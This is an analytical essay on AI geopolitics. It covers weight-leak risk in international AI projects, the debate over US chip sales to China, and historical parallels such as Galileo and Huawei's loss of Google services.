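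In Buchanan's terms, the risk of leaks is a form of crowding. Suppose a $10 billion project holds its weights in every member country, again with a 2% risk of a leak from each. If a leak would cost every member $5 billion, the best size is 11 members, because a twelfth would add more in expected losses than it saved the others in costs. If a leak would cost each member $20 billion, the best size is only five. Sharing a service instead of weights removes most of this crowding, so the club can grow until it runs short of chips to serve everyone.

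A count of a coalition's members should include their contractors, who can also leak its secrets. In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium together. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project from 1972 to 1975 and took home designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A partner's vetting can also fail, as it did with Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos as part of the British mission and passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

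Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, a thief would need parts from six. If each part had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of six leaking that year would be about one in 200 million. That figure covers only the stored copy. The chips need usable weights to run the model, so a thief could attack the data centre instead.

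### Defection and doubts about promised access

A member may also leak or leave on purpose. Suppose membership is worth $1 billion a year to a country that discounts the future by 10% a year, which makes its future membership worth about $10 billion today. If its partners have a 30% chance of discovering a leak and would expel the country for it, leaking costs the country an expected $3 billion, so only a larger reward would tempt it.

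The fear of losing future membership restrains a country less if it expects the next model to settle the contest, because membership would then matter little afterwards. The danger is greatest with the strongest member, which can manage without the others. Forethought therefore wants the leaders of all founding countries to have kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States seizes the centres after the project reaches AGI. But kill switches would also give spies and hostile insiders something new to attack.

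North Korea shows how a weaker member can defect. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other members could impose sanctions but could not take back what North Korea had learned.

Allies have reason to doubt the leader's promises as well. In 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to continue full nuclear collaboration after the war. Two years later, Congress passed a law that ended the collaboration. Most members didn't know of the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

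Similarly, in the early 1970s, the United States sought to protect Intelsat's monopoly by agreeing to launch the French and German Symphonie satellites only if they didn't compete with it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for a rocket of their own, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and went on to win much of the commercial launch market.

Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even harder to believe for AI than for satellite navigation, because private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors own the models. They want allies to negotiate guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. They also advise governments to keep downloaded copies of open-weight models, and enough chips to run them, as a fallback.

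Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and shouldn't cut valuable ties. A modest fallback may be enough to keep a hospital or power company running through a cutoff. It also makes it easier to stay out of a coalition, so the leader has to offer its allies better terms to keep them.

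## When chokepoints and moats weaken each other

A leader that refuses to supply a rival loses the customers and developers it might have gained there. Supplying everyone gains their support but gives rivals something to use or copy. The dispute over selling American AI chips to China is the clearest example, because both sides claim to be protecting the American lead.

### The case for selling chips to China

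Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States needs Chinese developers to build on American technology. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China. He fears they will tune open-weight models to Huawei's chips, and that customers in the Middle East and elsewhere will then buy whatever chips run those models best. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's model came out on Huawei chips first.

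In an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025), David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, gave two reasons for selling older chips to China. He said the sales take customers from Huawei, which "deprives Huawei of revenue that they can use to then scale up", and keep several hundred thousand Chinese developers writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. He expected Huawei to grow large enough to export cheap chips worldwide if it had the Chinese market to itself.

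Neither man proposed selling China every chip. Sacks wanted to sell only "lagging" chips such as the H200, and Huang wanted American laboratories to have the first chance to buy the newest ones.

Huang has a commercial interest. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, according to Fortune (2025). The zero can only refer to sales at that time, because an analyst quoted by The Straits Times puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market for all of 2025 at 55%.

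### The case for withholding them

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones, because Chinese factories can't meet demand. It estimates that without sales or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to less than seven times, and to about 1.3 times in the most extreme scenario. The result depends on how many chips China buys and how much American developers use a 4-bit number format that the H200 doesn't support.

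The report also questions how much protection selling only older chips provides, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. By the report's calculation, Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. The H200 also competes with Nvidia's newer chips for the same memory and factory capacity, so making a chip for China may mean one fewer for an American customer.

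The Council on Foreign Relations calls chip controls "the only U.S. policy capable of slowing China's AI progress". Carnegie Endowment (2025) is more concerned with whether the United States sells a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* mentions another objection to selling the chips, that China could use them for military work, spying or repression.

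An advantage in chips doesn't translate directly into a lead in models. With compute growing fivefold a year, the earlier method converts a 21-fold compute advantage into a lead of about 23 months and a fourfold advantage into about 10. Most estimates put China's lag at well under a year. Smuggling, rented chips, efficient methods and copying probably account for much of the difference, so the Institute for Progress's range overstates the lead in models that was at stake.

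### Whether China would build its own chips anyway

Both cases relied on the assumption that Chinese companies would buy the chips if Washington allowed it, but the Chinese government has mostly stopped them. Washington began licensing the weaker H20 in August 2025, and the next month Beijing banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that supports H200 sales. Sacks conceded to Hewitt in December that Beijing was refusing the chips "because they want to be independent". The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* reports that by July 2026 US officials were calling the number of Nvidia processors shipped to China since the H200 approval "trivial". Nobody has therefore seen how large H200 sales would affect Huawei or the American lead.

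China's government wanted domestic chips long before the first broad US export controls in 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018. This supports the view that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever the US did.

Chinese companies, by contrast, preferred Nvidia for as long as they could get it. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu began testing alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. Switching from Nvidia's chips was expected to take about three months and cost a lot at first, but later switches would be easier. Huang claimed in the Patel interview that forcing Nvidia out accelerated China's chip industry, according to thetranscriptdesk's transcript, *Jensen Huang*. He is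 probably right that the controls gave private buyers a reason to cooperate with a policy they might otherwise have resisted.

The argument for selling has another weakness. Chinese officials can hear it too, and it is hard to make customers dependent once they know that is the purpose of the sale. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged H20 purchases. Phelix Lee, a Morningstar analyst, told The Business Times that Huang's arguments had alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on foreign chips.

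Export controls use a hard chokepoint, the supply of advanced chips, but they can weaken a soft moat, developers' reliance on Nvidia's CUDA software. Chinese developers who can't reliably buy Nvidia chips have more reason to move their work to domestic hardware and the software that supports it. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% over roughly four years. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls, so his assessment is not a neutral one.

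### Chinese orders before and after the November rule

Chinese companies were already turning to domestic chips before the United States restricted offshore rental in November 2026. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey that June, Chinese technology executives said 30% of their AI chip spending went to local suppliers, and they expected 46% over the next 12 months. Beijing had ordered companies to find alternatives to Nvidia. It also plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years and to get at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, from local suppliers.

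The rule pushed companies further toward Chinese chips. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a December Reuters report in The Straits Times, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much to move.

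Chinese cloud companies can't replace everything they lose. Reuters' sources expect the companies' total investment in AI to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. The rule also hurts the suppliers that would replace Nvidia. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers and is steering them towards much older manufacturing processes.

Chinese developers have reported delays as well. Moonshot warned that without overseas chips, the time between its major releases could increase from six months to more than a year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5, scheduled for November, and that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it may not explain the whole delay.

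Demand for Nvidia's chips remains large. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia cards worth nearly $70 billion, though these were not firm orders. The average price was under $12,000 per card, well below an H200's, so many of the cards must have been less powerful models.

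Huang's fear shows one sign of coming true. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek failed with an earlier model on the same family of chips. If V5 succeeds, other Chinese developers will have a working example to follow, and Huawei's engineers will have learned how to support a frontier training run.

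### When lost demand would slow Huawei

The central disagreement is over what limits Chinese chip production. Selling Nvidia's chips in China will hold Huawei back only if Huawei is short of customers. If the limit is equipment and memory, Huawei will sell everything it makes anyway. In 2026, SMIC was running near capacity and buyers were queuing, so the shortage was in supply. Sales by Nvidia would have shortened the queue without leaving Huawei's chips unsold.

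Demand could still matter over a longer period, because a company that is sure of its customers can borrow and build more. Suppose China makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in the first year, about what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in 2026. Suppose also, with invented growth rates, that Chinese output doubles every year without competition from Nvidia, but grows by only 50% a year if Nvidia sells China two million H200s annually. H200s are about as fast as H100s.

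| Year | Nvidia chips bought so far | Chinese chips not made so far | Effect on China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 million | 0 | +2.0 million |
| 2 | 4.0 million | 0.4 million | +3.6 million |
| 3 | 6.0 million | 2.0 million | +4.0 million |
| 4 | 8.0 million | 6.1 million | +1.9 million |
| 5 | 10.0 million | 15.7 million | −5.7 million |

Under these assumptions, which favour selling, China has more computing power for the first four years and less from the fifth year on. If equipment and memory limit Chinese output to the same growth in both cases, the last column never turns negative.

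How much the later years matter depends on the aim. Patel argued to Huang that the next few years are critical because models are learning to carry out serious cyberattacks. Huang replied that this made it even more important for the world's models to run on American technology. That would help Nvidia in the market, but when Patel asked how it would prevent the attacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

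Huang also said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane amount" of computing power that China has in abundance. If he is right, withholding chips won't keep China from reaching the same capability, but it may delay China and give defenders more time.

Patel also doubted that sales would make China dependent. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, and Chinese companies still built strong competitors. Huang answered that people can change cars easily, whereas computing platforms such as the x86 and Arm processor designs are hard to leave. Experience with CUDA partly supports him, but the largest American developers already use several kinds of chip. A large Chinese company under orders from its government has even more reason to adopt other chips.

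### GPS and Galileo

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though nobody had cut off its access to GPS. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, partly to avoid depending on a system that another government could degrade or switch off.

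The Commission expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion and to start in 2008. The first services began in December 2016, after Europe had spent more than €10 billion. Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, but it is now at least as accurate as the free GPS signal. Since 2023 it has also offered free corrections that can reduce the error to about 20 centimetres.

The United States stopped degrading GPS a year after the Commission's proposal, but Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway. Better service did not remove the worry that Washington could degrade the signal again. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits this pattern, though Beijing, like the European governments that backed Galileo, also wanted to help its own industry.

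Europe's Galileo system did little damage to the American lead in satellite navigation, since most phones use both Galileo and GPS, but it ended Washington's ability to leave Europe without a position signal. Washington had worried about this early on, and in 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed on signals that let the United States jam Galileo's civilian service in a war zone without disrupting its own military signal.

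### Huawei without Google

Huawei lost access to Google's services much more suddenly. In May 2019 the US government put the company on the Entity List, and Google stopped licensing its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open-source part of Android, but its new phones came without Google's app store, Maps or Gmail.

Huawei said the restrictions had cost its consumer business at least $10 billion in sales in 2019. It announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, that August and set aside $1 billion to attract app developers. The first phone versions still ran Android apps. In October 2024, more than five years after the cutoff, Huawei released a version that didn't run them. That version had about 15,000 apps and services, compared with well over a million in Google's store.

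By early 2024 HarmonyOS had 17% of the Chinese smartphone market, slightly more than Apple's iOS, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Worldwide it had about 4%. The Google cutoff made little difference to Chinese customers because their government already blocked Google's services. European customers lost apps they used every day, and many bought other phones. A separate US restriction on Huawei's phone chips in 2020 also hurt its sales, so the Google cutoff doesn't explain the whole decline.

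The case suggests that a substitute can succeed in a protected home market long before it can compete abroad. Huawei's growth within China may therefore come much sooner than the worldwide exports of cheap chips that Sacks predicted. Writing an operating system is also easier to speed up than building chip factories, which need machines that Huawei can't buy.

### What allies did after the June 2026 shutdown

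When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied leaders responded mainly by asking Washington for coordination and exemptions, which takes far fewer resources than building a frontier model. The shutdown also ended within weeks for most users, leaving little time to build anything in response.

Many governments had begun investing in their own AI before the June shutdown. That April, Chatham House linked the growth of these projects to unpredictable American policy and advised like-minded states to spread their digital infrastructure among themselves. Any new spending after June is therefore hard to attribute to the shutdown alone.

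An AI version of Galileo would be much harder to build. GPS was a fairly stable target, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a government planned for today's frontier and took five years to reach it, the frontier would by then cost 32 to 525 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control where models run and how people use them, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

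Allies can instead keep an open-weight model as a fallback, but the strongest ones are Chinese. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic. Downloading it is cheaper and faster than building a substitute like Galileo, and it sends developers to American companies' Chinese competitors. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people usually assume.

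### Why wide access invites copying

Building a moat can also weaken a chokepoint. A developer that wants user data, or wants programmers to build on its model, has to let many people use it. Any of them can collect the model's answers, and a distiller, who trains another model on those answers, only has to look like another customer.

The developer can extend its lead over distillers by delaying a model's release. If it waits *h* months and distillers then need *d* months to copy the skills they can see, its lead in those skills is *h + d* months. If copying takes four months, a three-month wait extends the lead to seven. But if the new model would have brought in an extra $500 million a month (an invented figure), the wait costs $1.5 billion. The developer also gets no user data from the model during the wait, and outsiders can't build products on it. A rival that does its own research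 isn't delayed and may release a comparable model first.

Developers therefore look for a compromise. Anthropic offered Fable 5 widely and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners, much as Sacks wanted to sell China older chips and keep the newest at home. This split can't protect ordinary programming skill, which is what most paying customers want.

Excluding Chinese users altogether has a similar drawback to the chip controls, because it leaves those users and their data to Chinese developers. Since distillers still get access through resellers, the restriction may keep out more ordinary users than distillers.

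### Where chips and customers protect each other

A shortage of chips makes stolen weights less useful. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after launching its own model, Kimi K3, in July. In mid-November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would accept because it needed the computing power for training. A thief with an equally good model would face the same shortage.

The protection is weaker against a thief who needs only a few copies. Patel pointed out to Huang that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. Suppose 20 H100s can hold a stolen model and run 100 hacking sessions at once. A thousand sessions would then need 200 chips, which an intelligence agency could easily get, while a million would need 200,000, or nearly 5% of Chinese companies' total computing power by the earlier estimate. Chip controls can limit the scale of an attack but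 can't prevent a small one.

Customers, in turn, help pay for the leader's next chips and models. The Carnegie Endowment describes how more chips make better products, which bring in revenue for further research. It notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. Revenue from users must therefore cover much more than the cost of serving them.

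Nvidia has not needed Chinese customers to keep this cycle going. It forecast $130 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter of its financial year, excluding any data-centre sales to China, and American cloud companies are still short of chips. As long as that shortage lasts, selling to China does little to fund American research.

China's chip shortage also helps American companies keep their customers abroad. The Institute for Progress warned that with enough H200s, Chinese cloud companies could compete for customers in other countries. At present they struggle to serve customers at home, and Huawei has few chips to export while Chinese buyers are still waiting. The American advantage depends on the equipment and memory controls, and it will shrink if Chinese factories learn to do without the restricted items.
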